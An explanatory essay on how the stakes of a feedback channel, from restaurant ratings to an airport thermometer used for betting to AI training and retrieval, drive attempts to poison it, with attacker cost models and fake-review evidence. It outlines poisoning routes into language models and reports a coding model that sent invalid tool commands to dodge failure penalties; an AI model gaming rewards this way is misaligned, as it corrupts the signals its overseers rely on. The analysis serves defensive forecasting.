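# How the stakes attached to a feedback channel shape attempts to poison it

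## Feedback channels, stakes and poisoning

A feedback channel is any route by which input from people whom a decision-maker neither employs nor knows changes what the decision-maker or a model does. The input may be restaurant ratings, encyclopedia edits, market prices, comments, votes, or web pages from which AI systems learn to answer questions. These channels gather knowledge that no single organisation could easily collect, but they also give anyone who cares about the resulting decision a reason to submit something false. Economists call this manipulation, and machine learning researchers call it poisoning. Some channels attract a steady stream of attempts and others almost none, and the difference has a good deal to do with who stands to gain.

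### The parts of a channel

A restaurant's star rating on a review site is a small, familiar example. The contributors are mostly diners, though the site can seldom be sure that an account holder ever ate there. A rule, perhaps a plain average, combines their ratings. Somebody uses the result to decide where to eat tonight. Those who gain or lose from that decision include the owner, the restaurant across the street and the diner.

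The aggregation rule determines how far one contribution can move the signal. Suppose a site shows a plain average and many diners look only at restaurants with four stars or more. A restaurant averaging 3.9 needs four more five-star reviews to reach 4.0 if it has 40 reviews, and 40 more if it has 400. The effect of those extra reviews also depends on how diners use the average. Lifting it from 3.6 to 3.7 takes about as many reviews as lifting it from 3.9 to 4.0, but changes nothing for a diner who filters at four.

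### Stakes and payoff

The stakes of a channel are the total value, to everyone who cares, of the decisions that depend on it. An attacker's payoff is what that attacker gains if the signal moves the way they want. The two can differ greatly, but for a single restaurant's rating they are fairly similar, since the owner collects much of the value of a better rating.

The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris is an odd feedback channel, because nobody outside the weather service is supposed to contribute to it, but it shows unusually clearly how a channel's stakes can differ from the payoff for poisoning it. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that pilots and air traffic controllers rely on the weather station's readings for take-offs and landings, choosing runways and spacing aircraft. The stakes therefore include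 the safety of everyone who flies there. Yet almost nobody gains when the thermometer reads five degrees too high, and the thousands of passengers have an interest only in an accurate reading.

Polymarket, a site where people bet on real-world events, also used the same readings to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. On the evenings of April 6 and April 15, 2026, the recorded temperature jumped by 4°C and 5°C. The second jump, from 16.9°C to 21.9°C, took twelve minutes and came after the day had begun to cool. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reported that no other station in the area recorded it and that one anonymous trader turned a $119 bet into a profit of $21,398. The French weather service complained to the police, and the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on May 4,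 according to ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from the French gambling regulator. Tampering was still only a suspicion in July, when the regulator wrote that sensors "may have been hacked".

If somebody did tamper, the bets are the obvious reason. Aircraft already depended on the reading, so the bets added little to its stakes, but they raised what an anonymous stranger could gain by tampering from roughly nothing to about $21,000. The total bet would have been a poor guide to that gain, since the conspicuous winner's profit was about 1.5 per cent of the roughly $1.4 million that traders bet over the two days.

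Insurance was another source of payoffs at the station. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who was among those to report the anomaly, monitors the station because his firm certifies insurance that pays out when the weather meets set conditions, according to Insurance Journal. A policyholder could in principle also gain from a false reading, but would be named in a contract, while the trader was identified only by a username. On April 19, Polymarket switched to a sensor at Le Bourget, another Paris airport. This moved the bettors' payoff to a different instrument but hardly changed the stakes at Charles de Gaulle, where aircraft needed the thermometer as much as before.

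### What counts as poisoning

Poisoning means deliberately feeding false or slanted input into a channel to change a decision or what a model learns. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from the Israeli Institute for National Security Studies, also defines poisoning as intentional, though he applies the term mainly to the data that train machine-learning systems. He distinguishes attackers who want to change particular outputs from those who want to make the whole system unreliable. On the review site, the first kind of attacker might be a rival of one restaurant, and the second a competing review site.

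Bad input often has innocent causes. A diner might review the wrong branch of a chain by mistake. Such errors may be common, but they favour nobody in particular, and there is no reason for them to increase when a good rating becomes more valuable. The sample of contributors can also be biased. If people mostly write reviews after a wonderful evening or a dreadful one, every review can be sincere while the average misrepresents the ordinary meal. That bias would exist even if no one stood to gain from the rating.

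Improving the measured number without improving the thing measured is harder to separate from poisoning. A restaurant owner might notice that reviewers dwell on dessert, move the kitchen's best cook there, and let the main courses get worse. The ratings would go up, and the reviews would still be sincere. The same problem occurs in schools. In an American experiment in Texarkana around 1970, private contractors whose pay depended on pupils' gains on an achievement test taught the pupils the answers to particular test questions. The pupils' answers were their own, but the scores no longer measured what they had learned in general.

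Whether an attempt to get better reviews counts as poisoning depends on whether it makes the contributor's report false or slanted. A restaurant owner who offers every table a free dessert isn't poisoning the channel, because the dessert changes the meal being reviewed. Offering the dessert only in return for five stars is poisoning, because the owner is buying a false report. A campaign that invites only delighted guests to write is also poisoning, since "slanted" covers true statements that somebody has selected to mislead. People will disagree about borderline cases, and anyone who counts poisoning attempts has to decide beforehand which cases to include.

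Such a count measures the poisoning pressure on a channel, which is the number of attempts in a period and the effort put into them, whether or not they succeed. Pressure is separate from damage, since a well-guarded channel can be under heavy pressure and show no harm, while an unguarded one can stay clean because nobody has attacked it.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The idea that people corrupt a measure once something depends on it usually goes by one of two names, both from the 1970s. One of them, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer by the quantity of money, and each country tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had targeted. The British economist Charles Goodhart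 remarked at a conference in Sydney that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, traces the first reference to the law to his paper on British monetary management. In the paper's reprint in *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart (1984) called the British experience since 1971 "troublesome and at times unhappy".

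Goodhart later described his remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" with only limited observation behind it, in an account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). Most people now know it in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is more sweeping. Goodhart wrote of a tendency, and of a relationship between two quantities. That relationship can fail without anyone reporting a false figure, for example when banks and borrowers change their habits in response to a new policy.

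He did name some of the people who respond. Those under control adjust their behaviour to meet the target. The authorities also want to show that they have met it, and may ignore manipulation they see so they can claim success. For the same reason, if the owner of a channel benefits from its good name, the owner's count of attacks is likely to be low.

Campbell's law is more directly relevant to poisoning. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, proposed in the mid-1970s that the more officials rely on a quantitative social indicator for their decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His best illustration compares Chicago's vote totals with its census figures. The vote count had elaborate protections and the census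 had few, yet people in the region trusted the census and distrusted the vote totals. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, while the census had decided very little until shortly before he wrote. It is hard to explain why the less protected figures were cleaner by looking only at how easy each channel was to attack.

Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, and one city's reputation for crooked elections is thin support for a law. Both laws also have gaps as guides to forecasting. Neither identifies who will manipulate the measure. Campbell's examples mostly concern people whose own work is being judged, such as police departments that left complaints unrecorded to improve their rate of solved crimes, while the attackers of a review site or an AI system may have no connection to it. Campbell's phrase "the more" gives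 the direction of the effect but not its size, so a forecaster cannot use it to judge whether to expect ten attempts or ten thousand. Neither law accounts for how much money or effort manipulation takes. The "use" of an indicator, in Campbell's sense, corresponds to stakes. Applied to the airport thermometer, his law would predict trouble as soon as aircraft depended on it, but the trouble that made the news came with the bets.

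### Three routes into an AI system

A language model is a program that learns from text how to continue it, and so how to answer questions. Text and ratings from outsiders reach the model by three main routes, which differ greatly in speed.

Pretraining data is the large body of text, mostly scraped from the web, that a language model first learns from. A crawler copies public pages, the developer filters them and removes duplicates, and training adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) until it predicts the text well. Anthropic describes this kind of process for its Claude Fable 5 model, with private datasets and machine-generated text added.

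Text published after a model's cutoff date can only be used to train a later model. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Fable 5, and Anthropic dated the model's system card, the document that reports its training and testing, June 9, 2026. Even the newest text in the training data therefore took about five months to affect the answers the public received. The delay is longer for text published just after the cutoff. Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 share the January cutoff, so a page posted in February was too late for all three. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Anthropic later had to add a notice about recent export controls to the standing instructions for Claude Opus 5, because the events happened after that model's cutoff.

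Data that enters a model by this route stays for as long as people use the model. In mid-2026 Anthropic still listed Claude Opus 3, whose training data ended in August 2023. Correcting a false web page does not fix a model that has already learned from it, but it can help the next model if no copies of the old page survive elsewhere.

In retrieval, an AI system fetches web pages while it answers, which changes the answer but not the model. A false page can affect answers as soon as the system's search tool finds it, possibly on the day somebody posts it, and the effect ends when the page disappears or the search tool stops returning it. Hershkovitz notes that retrieval extends the exposure to poisoning from the period before a model's release into the time when it is in use. An attacker can also ask the system a question and see immediately whether the page has worked, which is impossible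 with a model that has not been trained yet.

User-feedback training adjusts a model with the ratings, votes or choices of the people who use it. Developers can do this in occasional large rounds or almost continuously. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a fast form of this training used for Composer, the model behind the coding tool Cursor. The company deploys a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards and penalties, adjusts the weights, tests the result and releases it. One cycle takes about five hours. The signals include whether the model's edit stays in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied reply, so people contribute to this channel just by working.

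Because the signal is noisy, each training cycle draws on billions of tokens (word fragments) of user interactions, and a single user contributes a very small part of them. A change that does get through stays in the weights after the responses that caused it. It has no fixed end date, but the next cycles can reverse it if other users' feedback favors the opposite change.

Rewards can also go wrong without an attacker. Composer's training at first discarded every example in which the model had sent an invalid command to a software tool. The model learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. The fault was in the rule rather than in anything users had supplied, and Jackson and colleagues fixed it by counting invalid commands as failures.

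These delays affect who would try each route. Poisoning pretraining data is too slow for somebody who wants to sway an election next week, but a government that wants its version of a war to become common knowledge can wait.

### The forecaster's question

How many attempts will people make on a given channel over a given period, and how much effort will they put into them? The steps towards an answer run in this order:

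1. Describe the channel: who can contribute, what rule combines the input, which decision depends on it, and who gains or loses by that decision. An AI system needs a separate description for each route.
2. List the people who would gain if the signal moved, and estimate the payoff of each. The total stakes suggest where to look for them but cannot replace the estimates.
3. Estimate the entry threshold, which is the payoff above which an attack is worth its cost and risk to the attacker, and judge how many people on the list are above it.
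4. Find comparison cases, meaning older channels with a measured record of manipulation, and use their records to calibrate the number of attempts and the effort behind them. A good comparison resembles the new channel in who can contribute and in how concentrated the gains are.
5. Adjust for changes in what depends on the channel during the period, such as the opening of a betting market on a thermometer.
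6. State the forecast as a range, and fix in advance which events will count as attempts and whose records will supply the count.

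## How to estimate what an attacker gains and pays

### The decision of one attacker

A forecaster has to compare the attacker's payoff with what the attacker would have to spend and risk. The usual method comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, the American economist Gary Becker (1968) assumed that a person commits an offence if the utility he expects from it exceeds what he could get by using his time and other resources elsewhere. This explains offending by differences in people's "benefits and costs", without assuming that offenders have a special psychology.

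For poisoning, the condition is that an attacker acts when

pv > c + qF

Here p is the chance that the attack works, v is the payoff, c is the cost of trying (including what else the attacker could have earned in the time), q is the chance of getting caught, and F is the penalty, converted into money. Becker's formula takes the income from the offence as given, so it has no term for the chance of success. A formula for poisoning needs one because filters stop many attempts. Becker also writes p and f for what are q and F here.

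Dividing both sides by p gives the entry threshold:

T = (c + qF) / p

Suppose a restaurant owner can buy a batch of fake reviews for $500. The batch has a 50% chance of getting past the site's filter and a 5% chance of being exposed, which would cost the owner $10,000 in fines and lost business. The expected penalty is $500, so the total expected cost is $1,000. Dividing that by the 50% chance of success gives a threshold of $2,000. A better filter that lets through only a quarter of such batches would raise the threshold to $4,000. Halving the price of the reviews would lower it only from $2,000 to $1,500, because the expected penalty would stay the same.

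The same calculation gives a rough estimate for the Paris thermometer. If somebody did tamper with it and expected even odds of success, the winning trader's payout had an expected value of about $10,800. The attempt required a $119 bet and the effort of reaching the sensor. To cancel that gain, the tamperer would have had to expect something like a one-in-ten chance of a punishment they would pay $100,000 to avoid.

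Each term is easy to misjudge. Becker counted income as "monetary plus psychic", so v should include a vandal's amusement and a partisan's satisfaction, even though neither appears in financial records. The probability p is the chance that the signal moves and stays moved long enough for the attacker to benefit. And q is the attacker's own belief about the chance of getting caught, which may be far from the truth.

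The formula also treats q and F as interchangeable, since doubling either has the same effect on the threshold. Becker showed that this holds only for people who are indifferent to risk. Judges commonly hold that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, which in his model implies that offenders, on balance, like risk. Two studies he cites, covering seven serious crimes in the United States, also usually found that certainty deterred more. If poisoners resemble those offenders, a site would do better to double its detection rate than to double its fines, but evidence about crimes such as burglary may not apply to people who buy reviews.

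### From one attacker to many

Poisoning pressure depends on how many people are above the threshold, and so on how payoffs are spread across the population. Typically a few people stand to gain far more than the rest. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* points to wealth and fame as examples of such concentrated distributions. A common mathematical description is the Pareto distribution, in which the number of people whose payoff exceeds x is

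N × (v₀ / x)ᵃ

where N is the number of people who could gain anything, v₀ is the smallest payoff among them, and a is the tail exponent. The smaller the exponent, the more of the total gain belongs to a few people at the top.

Suppose the channel's influence grows by a factor s, perhaps because more diners consult the site, and everybody's payoff grows by the same factor. The number of people whose payoff exceeds the threshold T then grows from N(v₀/T)ᵃ to N(sv₀/T)ᵃ, which is sᵃ times as many. Doubling the influence doubles the number of potential attackers when a is 1 and multiplies it by 2.8 when a is 1.5.

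The table shows this calculation for 10,000 people and the $2,000 threshold. In the two Pareto columns, the smallest payoff starts at $100. The last column uses an exponential distribution with an average payoff of $200, in which very large payoffs are much rarer.

| Influence of the channel | Pareto, a = 1 | Pareto, a = 1.5 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 500 | 112 | fewer than 1 |
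| Doubled | 1,000 | 316 | 67 |
| Quadrupled | 2,000 | 894 | 821 |

The number grows faster when a is larger, even though a larger exponent means fewer big payoffs. This is because there are then more people just below the threshold for each person already above it.

To estimate a, a forecaster can rank the people who would gain, from largest payoff to smallest. If the tenth person would gain ten times as much as the hundredth, a is 1; if only 4.6 times as much, a is 1.5. The difference is tolerable when influence doubles, but after a tenfold rise there would be 10 times as many potential attackers if a is 1 and 32 times as many if a is 1.5.

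Growth of this kind need not change the average attacker's payoff. In a Pareto distribution with a = 1.5, the average payoff of those above a $2,000 threshold is $6,000, both before and after the channel's influence doubles. The existing attackers each stand to gain twice as much, but the newcomers, whose payoffs are just above $2,000, bring the average back to $6,000. When a is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average and the few largest payoffs dominate the total. A forecaster would then do better to study the few people with those payoffs individually.

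The effort behind each attempt can grow too, especially when people compete for rank. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) analyses tournaments in which N candidates spend resources to look best and only the winner gets a prize. Together, the candidates use up a fraction (N − 1)/N of the surplus, so two rivals waste half of it and ten waste 90 per cent. If the prize doubles, so does the spending. In this model, making better performance more expensive leaves the wasted share unchanged. The candidates are demonstrating real ability, so the result applies to poisoning only by analogy, but it suggests that a site which makes fake reviews more expensive may see fewer of them while its contributors spend as much on cheating as before. Forecasts should therefore estimate the number of attempts and the money spent on them separately.

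### Where the calculation breaks down

The simple rule holds only when the tail is heavy. In the exponential column of the table, the first doubling raises the number of attackers from almost none to 67 and the second multiplies it by twelve, so no single exponent describes the growth. A channel with a thin tail can look safe through several years of rising influence and then attract many attackers. The rule also fails if nobody is near the threshold. If the largest payoff on a channel is $300 and the threshold is $2,000, even a sixfold rise in influence brings in no one. If everybody who could gain is already attacking, only their effort can increase.

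An attacker's costs may rise with the stakes, because owners tend to guard valuable channels more closely. If the threshold grows in proportion to sᵇ, the number of people above it grows in proportion to sᵃ⁽¹⁻ᵇ⁾. When a is 1 and b is one half, doubling a channel's influence increases the number of potential attackers by 41 per cent, but when b is also 1, the number stays the same.

A few extra layers of defence can offset a large increase in attacks. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) models a system with several independent layers of defence, all of which an attacker has to get past. If each of ten layers fails 43 per cent of the time, about one attempt in 4,600 gets through. An eleventh layer with the same failure rate more than offsets a doubling in the number of attempts, and about eight more layers would offset a thousandfold increase. In the attack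 condition, the eleventh layer cuts p to 43 per cent of its previous value, which multiplies the entry threshold by 2.3.

Most of this advantage disappears when attackers learn from their failures. In the version of Lohn's model where a layer stays broken once an attacker gets past it, the same ten layers hold for only about 13 failed attempts on average, so the defender has to catch the attacker before then. The speed at which attackers can see results therefore matters a great deal, and retrieval is much more exposed in this respect than pretraining data. However, Lohn was writing about break-ins, which either succeed or fail. On a review site, each false rating that gets past the defenses moves the average a little, and an attacker may be satisfied with several partial successes.

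A better defence can also raise the stakes. *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, a 2026 working paper by Gans and Kominers, studies markets that use a gameable metric to set prices such as wages or credit terms. If gaming accounts for most of the variation in the metric, partly cleaning it up makes the market rely on it more. This reliance rises faster than exposure to gaming falls, so gaming increases. In their model, this does not happen when the metric only ranks people for a fixed number of places.

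Finally, attackers can reduce one another's gains. *Small World*, a study of several attackers seeking victims in one finite population, found that together they always extract less than a single attacker would alone. On a feedback channel, two restaurants that try to buy the top spot on a list can't both hold it. Each new attacker then lowers v for the others, so the number of attackers grows more slowly than sᵃ.

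### Why higher stakes can make a signal less informative

A rise in attempts does harm mainly because the people who rely on the signal often can't correct for it. Frankel and Kartik (2019) explained why in *Muddled Information*. In their model, each person has two hidden traits. The "natural action" is what the person would do if nothing depended on it. For an online seller, this could be the average rating from genuine customers. "Gaming ability" covers skill at manipulation, the private gain from it and willingness to cheat. An observer sees only one number that mixes both traits.

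The companion paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), has a version simple enough to calculate with:

x = η + mβγ

The observed signal is x = η + mβγ, where η is the person's natural action and mβγ is the inflation. Here γ is the person's gaming ability, β is the weight the decision-maker puts on the signal, and m, which is the same for everyone, represents the stakes or how easy the signal is to manipulate.

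If every seller had the same γ, all ratings would be inflated by the same amount, and a buyer could subtract it. Because sellers differ, a rating of 4.8 may come from an excellent seller or from an unscrupulous one. As m grows, more of the variation in ratings reflects scruples rather than quality. When the two traits are uncorrelated and equally spread out, the signal accounts for a share 1/(1 + (mβ)²) of the variation in true quality. This share is 80 per cent when mβ is 0.5, 50 per cent when it is 1 and 20 per cent when it is 2.

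Frankel and Kartik propose relying on the signal less than the data seem to justify. With m at 1, a decision-maker who ignores manipulation sets the weight β at 1, while one who keeps re-estimating as people respond settles at about 0.68. Committing in advance to about 0.59 gives the most accurate decisions, even though the cleaner data that result would tempt the decision-maker to raise the weight to 0.74. Underweighting works because it reduces v, the attacker's payoff. Competition makes it hard to sustain, since a bank that deliberately underuses credit scores will be at a disadvantage against banks that don't.

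This model has no entry threshold. The first bit of manipulation takes almost no effort or money, so everyone with some ability to game the channel does a little. That fits a restaurant owner who asks a cousin for a kind review much better than someone who has to reach a weather station to tamper with it. Channels where cheating can start small should show widespread mild slanting, while those where it takes a lot of effort or money to start should show a few serious attacks.

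*Stakes and Signals* also provides evidence against the prediction. It used a natural experiment in Brazil to compare similar students who took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes check on their schools or as an entrance exam for the country's top universities. The score gap between rich and poor students was wider on the high-stakes exam, as it would be if wealthier students had prepared for it. Yet the high-stakes scores better predicted how students did at college.

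Frankel and Kartik's theory allows for this. Their result assumes that the decision-maker cares mainly about the natural action, and it can reverse if gaming ability is also valuable. For example, a student who is good at preparing for an exam may also do well at university. A reversal is less likely with poisoning, because a seller's talent for faking reviews does nothing for the buyer. Frankel and Kartik think it plausible that unscrupulous sellers also cut corners on their products, in which case gaming ability would be a bad sign. The Brazilian result is good evidence that stakes don't always ruin a measure, but it is weak evidence about measures that people corrupt with false input.

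### The rule that corruption must cost more than it yields

Designers of blockchain oracles use the attack condition as a design rule. An oracle supplies facts about the outside world to smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that pay out automatically. A crop insurance contract, for example, needs rainfall data. The oracle project UMA assumes that anyone can corrupt such an oracle "for a price", and aims to keep the cost of corruption above the profit. UMA's *The Economics of Truth* (2025) equates the price of truth with that cost.

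The rule is the attack condition simplified to v > c. UMA's documentation assumes that blockchains have no "rule of law" apart from economic incentives, so qF is zero. An attacker who controls the vote is sure to succeed, so p is 1.

In UMA's system, holders of a digital token vote on disputed facts, so corrupting a vote costs as much as buying enough tokens to win it. OpenZeppelin (2020), a firm that audits blockchain code, described how the project meant to keep that price high. Whenever an attacker could gain more from corrupting the vote than a majority of the votes would cost, the system would use its fees to buy tokens, which should raise their price. Voters who agreed with the majority would also earn new tokens, which would shrink the others' share of the total.

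The rule does not reliably predict whether an attack will happen. Its v is the total a coalition of attackers could extract, which on some channels is close to the stakes. For the Paris thermometer, v would be a large part of the total bet, far more than the one conspicuous winner made. An oracle that fails the test may go unattacked for years because no single person can collect enough of the gain. An oracle that passes may still be at risk from someone who already owns many tokens, or whose payoff comes from outside the contracts the designers counted. This second problem is more serious, since the weather service in Paris had no say in whether strangers bet on its thermometer.

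The rule is still useful as a quick check. If corrupting a channel costs far less than one identifiable person would gain, and that person faces no real penalty, the forecaster should expect an attack unless there is a reason not to.

### Why most feasible attacks never happen

Many attacks that look cheap and profitable never take place. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) observes that most internet users ignore security advice and yet come to no apparent harm in a given year, which would be hard to explain if attackers always exploited the weakest point. The paper's explanation is that an attacker who targets many people has to make a profit on average across all attempts. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

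Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, traces an attacker's hidden costs to finding a suitable target first and turning access into money afterwards. People who imagine an attack usually think only of getting in.

Worthwhile targets are hard to pick out when they are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed. The attacker must then find a visible feature that is 500 times more common among worthwhile targets than among everyone else. Herley compares this with mammography, where decades of work have produced a test that flags cancers about 14.5 times as often as it flags healthy tissue.

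Thieves also have trouble getting paid, because banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers. They depend on intermediaries to pass the money on in a form that can't be reversed, and each intermediary can be used only once or twice. Herley reports that stolen bank credentials sold for fractions of a penny on the dollar. The owners of a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned just $2.7 million.

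A forecaster of poisoning should include all of these costs in c and average the gains over failed attacks as well as successful ones. But the costs differ greatly between attackers. A restaurant owner who wants better reviews has no search costs, since there is only one restaurant to promote, and earns money automatically when more diners arrive. Somebody who writes to thousands of strangers and threatens their ratings unless they pay has to both find victims and collect the money. The expected attacks that never happen should mostly be extortion of this kind.

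Getting a language model to repeat a false claim falls somewhere in between. A company knows which product it wants the model to praise, so it doesn't have to search for a target. But it earns nothing from the praise until somebody reads it and buys the product, and it may have trouble telling whether anyone has.

Herley's argument is out of date in one respect. He divided attacks into those whose cost barely rises with the number of targets, like spam, and those that need separate work for each target, like a scam built on research into one victim. Only a minority of attack types were in the first group. Language models now do some of the separate work at little cost, which moves attacks from the second group into the first. Lohn similarly expects AI to supply many attempts that differ from one another, whereas a conventional worm repeats the same attempt everywhere. Lowering the cost of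 this work doesn't help attackers much with getting paid, so Herley's argument still holds for attacks that were failing at that step.

Automation also complicates the count, because one person with a script can make a million attempts after a single decision. The Pareto calculation gives the number of people, so a forecaster who needs the number of attempts has to multiply by how many each person is likely to make.

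### Whether larger rewards make people lie

Experiments on lying cast doubt on the attack condition's assumption that people will submit false input whenever they would gain from it. In the standard design, a participant rolls a die in private and reports the result, and higher reports earn more money. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this type, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. This hardly changed when the rewards were 500 times larger, or when people made the report up to 50 times. These results give some reason to doubt that doubling a channel's influence would double the number of attackers.

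Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017) found that larger rewards did increase lying, but only when exposure was impossible. They compared a game in which the experimenter might find out about a lie with one in which participants chose a number in their heads before rolling, so nobody could know. *Eliciting dishonesty in online experiments* supports their interpretation. In its two online games, participants either drew at random on a screen that the researcher could monitor or compared the draw with a colour they had only thought of. Observability had such a strong effect that it tended to hide other differences. Some of the null results on rewards may therefore reflect a fear of looking dishonest, which belongs in qF in the attack condition. An anonymous account removes much of that fear.

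*The Truth About Lies*, by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, pooled 565 experiments and found that larger rewards increased dishonesty in games where the lie misleads another player, but not in games like the die roll. Misleading another person is closer to what a poisoner does. But these games are harder to interpret, because lying also changes how much money the other player gets, and some players care about that for its own sake. In the field, higher stakes can even increase honesty. Cohn and colleagues (2019) found that people were more likely to return a lost wallet if it had more money in it.

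One reply is that high stakes mainly change who takes part, and have much less effect on how an average person behaves. The arithmetic supports this. With a = 1, 500 of the 10,000 people in the table start above the threshold. If only one in ten people would ever cheat, 50 of them attack. When the channel's influence doubles, 1,000 are above the threshold and 100 attack. The number of attackers has doubled, but the share of the population that cheats has risen only from 0.5 to 1 per cent. In an experiment with 200 typical people, that would be the difference between one liar and two, which is too small to detect.

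Experiments also remove the selection that the reply depends on. They recruit ordinary people and offer them all the same reward, while the people who consider poisoning a channel are those with the most to gain from it and the fewest scruples. The range of rewards is limited as well. Five hundred times ten cents is only $50, and we can learn little from a reward of that size about somebody who could make $20,000.

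So the laboratory findings suggest adding a factor w, the share of people who are willing to cheat at all:

number of attackers = w × N × (sv₀ / T)ᵃ

A small w lowers the forecast at every level of influence but leaves the growth rate at sᵃ. The weakest point in the reply is that this holds only if willingness is unrelated to payoff. Large firms often have the most to gain, but they have reputations to lose and lawyers to restrain them. If they are more scrupulous than small firms, growth will be slower than sᵃ. If unscrupulous people move into the businesses where cheating is most profitable, it will be faster. Willingness can also spread through trade, because one seller of fake reviews can serve hundreds of customers who would never have written one themselves.

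The experiments can't supply a value for w either, because an average of one quarter of the possible gains could mean that a quarter of people lie as much as they can, or that nearly everyone lies a little. Estimates of w have to come from channels where someone has counted the attackers.

Account histories can test the claim that higher stakes mostly change who takes part, so an unseen dishonest minority can't be used to explain every result. If the claim is right, most of the additional false input after a channel gains influence should come from newcomers with something identifiable to gain, while established contributors carry on much as before. If larger rewards corrupt people in general, established contributors should also submit more false input.

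## What fake reviews show about payoff and effort

Online reviews are the best-measured comparison for other feedback channels, because researchers can often see what a business stood to gain and then look for traces of cheating. Nobody can count fake reviews directly, and estimates of how common they are vary widely. Watson, Matherly and Kirmani report in *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform* that Yelp and TripAdvisor remove up to 9 per cent of submitted reviews in a typical year as fraudulent or not credible, and cite an industry estimate that around 30 per cent of online reviews may be fake. In *Controlling Fake Reviews*, Yasui (2023) quotes a 2018 Washington Post report in which detection software classed as suspicious 51 per cent of Amazon reviews of Bluetooth headphones and 67 per cent of those for testosterone boosters.

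Removed, suspicious and fake reviews are different things, so a forecaster can't apply any of these rates to another channel without knowing what it counts. Comparisons between businesses are more useful than totals, but the attack condition also includes cost and penalty, so a comparison is informative about payoff only if both stay roughly the same.

### Hotels and their neighbours

In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) compared the reviews of 2,931 American hotels on TripAdvisor and Expedia in October 2011. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night there through the site in the previous six months. A fake review on Expedia therefore needed a paid booking and a credit card, which made it more expensive and easier to trace.

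For each hotel, they subtracted the share of five-star reviews on Expedia from the share on TripAdvisor, and did the same for one- and two-star reviews. They then looked for the kinds of hotel with unusually large gaps. The subtraction removes the effect of a hotel's real quality, and comparing kinds of hotel removes general differences between the sites, such as TripAdvisor's harsher reviewers, who gave an average of 3.52 stars compared with 3.95 on Expedia.

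The five-star gap was 2.4 percentage points larger for independent hotels than for chain hotels, and 3.1 points larger for hotels with small owners than for those whose owners had many properties. For an average hotel with 120 TripAdvisor reviews, 37 of them five-star, the two effects add up to about seven extra positive reviews. A hotel within half a kilometre of an independent hotel with a small owner had about six more negative reviews than an isolated hotel, which had 30 on average. Because this method measures differences between kinds of hotel, it would miss any fakes that all hotels posted in equal numbers.

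Mayzlin and colleagues attribute the ownership effect mainly to the penalty. A fake review helps only the hotel it describes, but exposure can hurt all of an owner's hotels. When an executive at the Clare Inn in Ireland solicited positive reviews, TripAdvisor put a warning on that hotel's page and removed reviews of other hotels in the group. Archon Hospitality, a company in the American sample, owned 41 hotels. If exposure cost each of 41 hotels $10,000, the entry threshold in the earlier example of a $500 batch of fake reviews would rise from $2,000 to $42,000.

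Ownership also changes the payoff. An owner who runs a hotel keeps its profits, while an employee of a large company gains little from a better rating and might be fired for faking reviews. Independent hotels have no national brand to protect, and they depend more on reviews because travellers don't already know them. The estimate of seven reviews therefore reflects both payoff and penalty, and can't show on its own how faking responds to either.

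The results for neighbours come closer to isolating the effect of payoff. A bad review sends guests to nearby competitors, so an isolated hotel has few obvious attackers. Having a neighbour raised the gap in negative reviews by 3.0 points if the neighbours were all chain hotels with small owners. If one of them belonged to an owner of many hotels, the increase was 2.5 points smaller, leaving less than half a point. Yet a hotel gains about as much from a neighbour's bad review whether its owner is small or large. The payoff seems to have led to little cheating where the penalty was heavy or the staff didn't share in the profits.

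These negative reviews are better evidence of fraud than the positive ones. TripAdvisor's users may simply like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do, which would explain some of the extra five-star reviews. It is much harder to see why they would dislike a Fairfield Inn because of who owns a nearby Days Inn. But the estimates are imprecise, and the 3.0-point effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 5.3 points.

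### Reputation and competition

In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) studied restaurants on Yelp, using reviews flagged by Yelp's filter as a stand-in for fakes. Flagged reviews were more common for restaurants with low ratings, independent restaurants, and those with more close competitors. Manipulation also increased after a restaurant's reputation fell.

A drop in reputation is useful for studying payoff because it affects one restaurant while the price of a fake review and the strictness of the filter stay the same. A restaurant that has just lost half a star has customers to win back, but it may also have less to lose from exposure, so the penalty for getting caught may not be quite constant. The evidence also depends on Yelp's filter, which can flag only the kinds of reviews Yelp designed it to detect. If it flags reviews of unpopular restaurants more readily, or catches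 clumsy fakes and misses good ones, the pattern partly reflects the filter.

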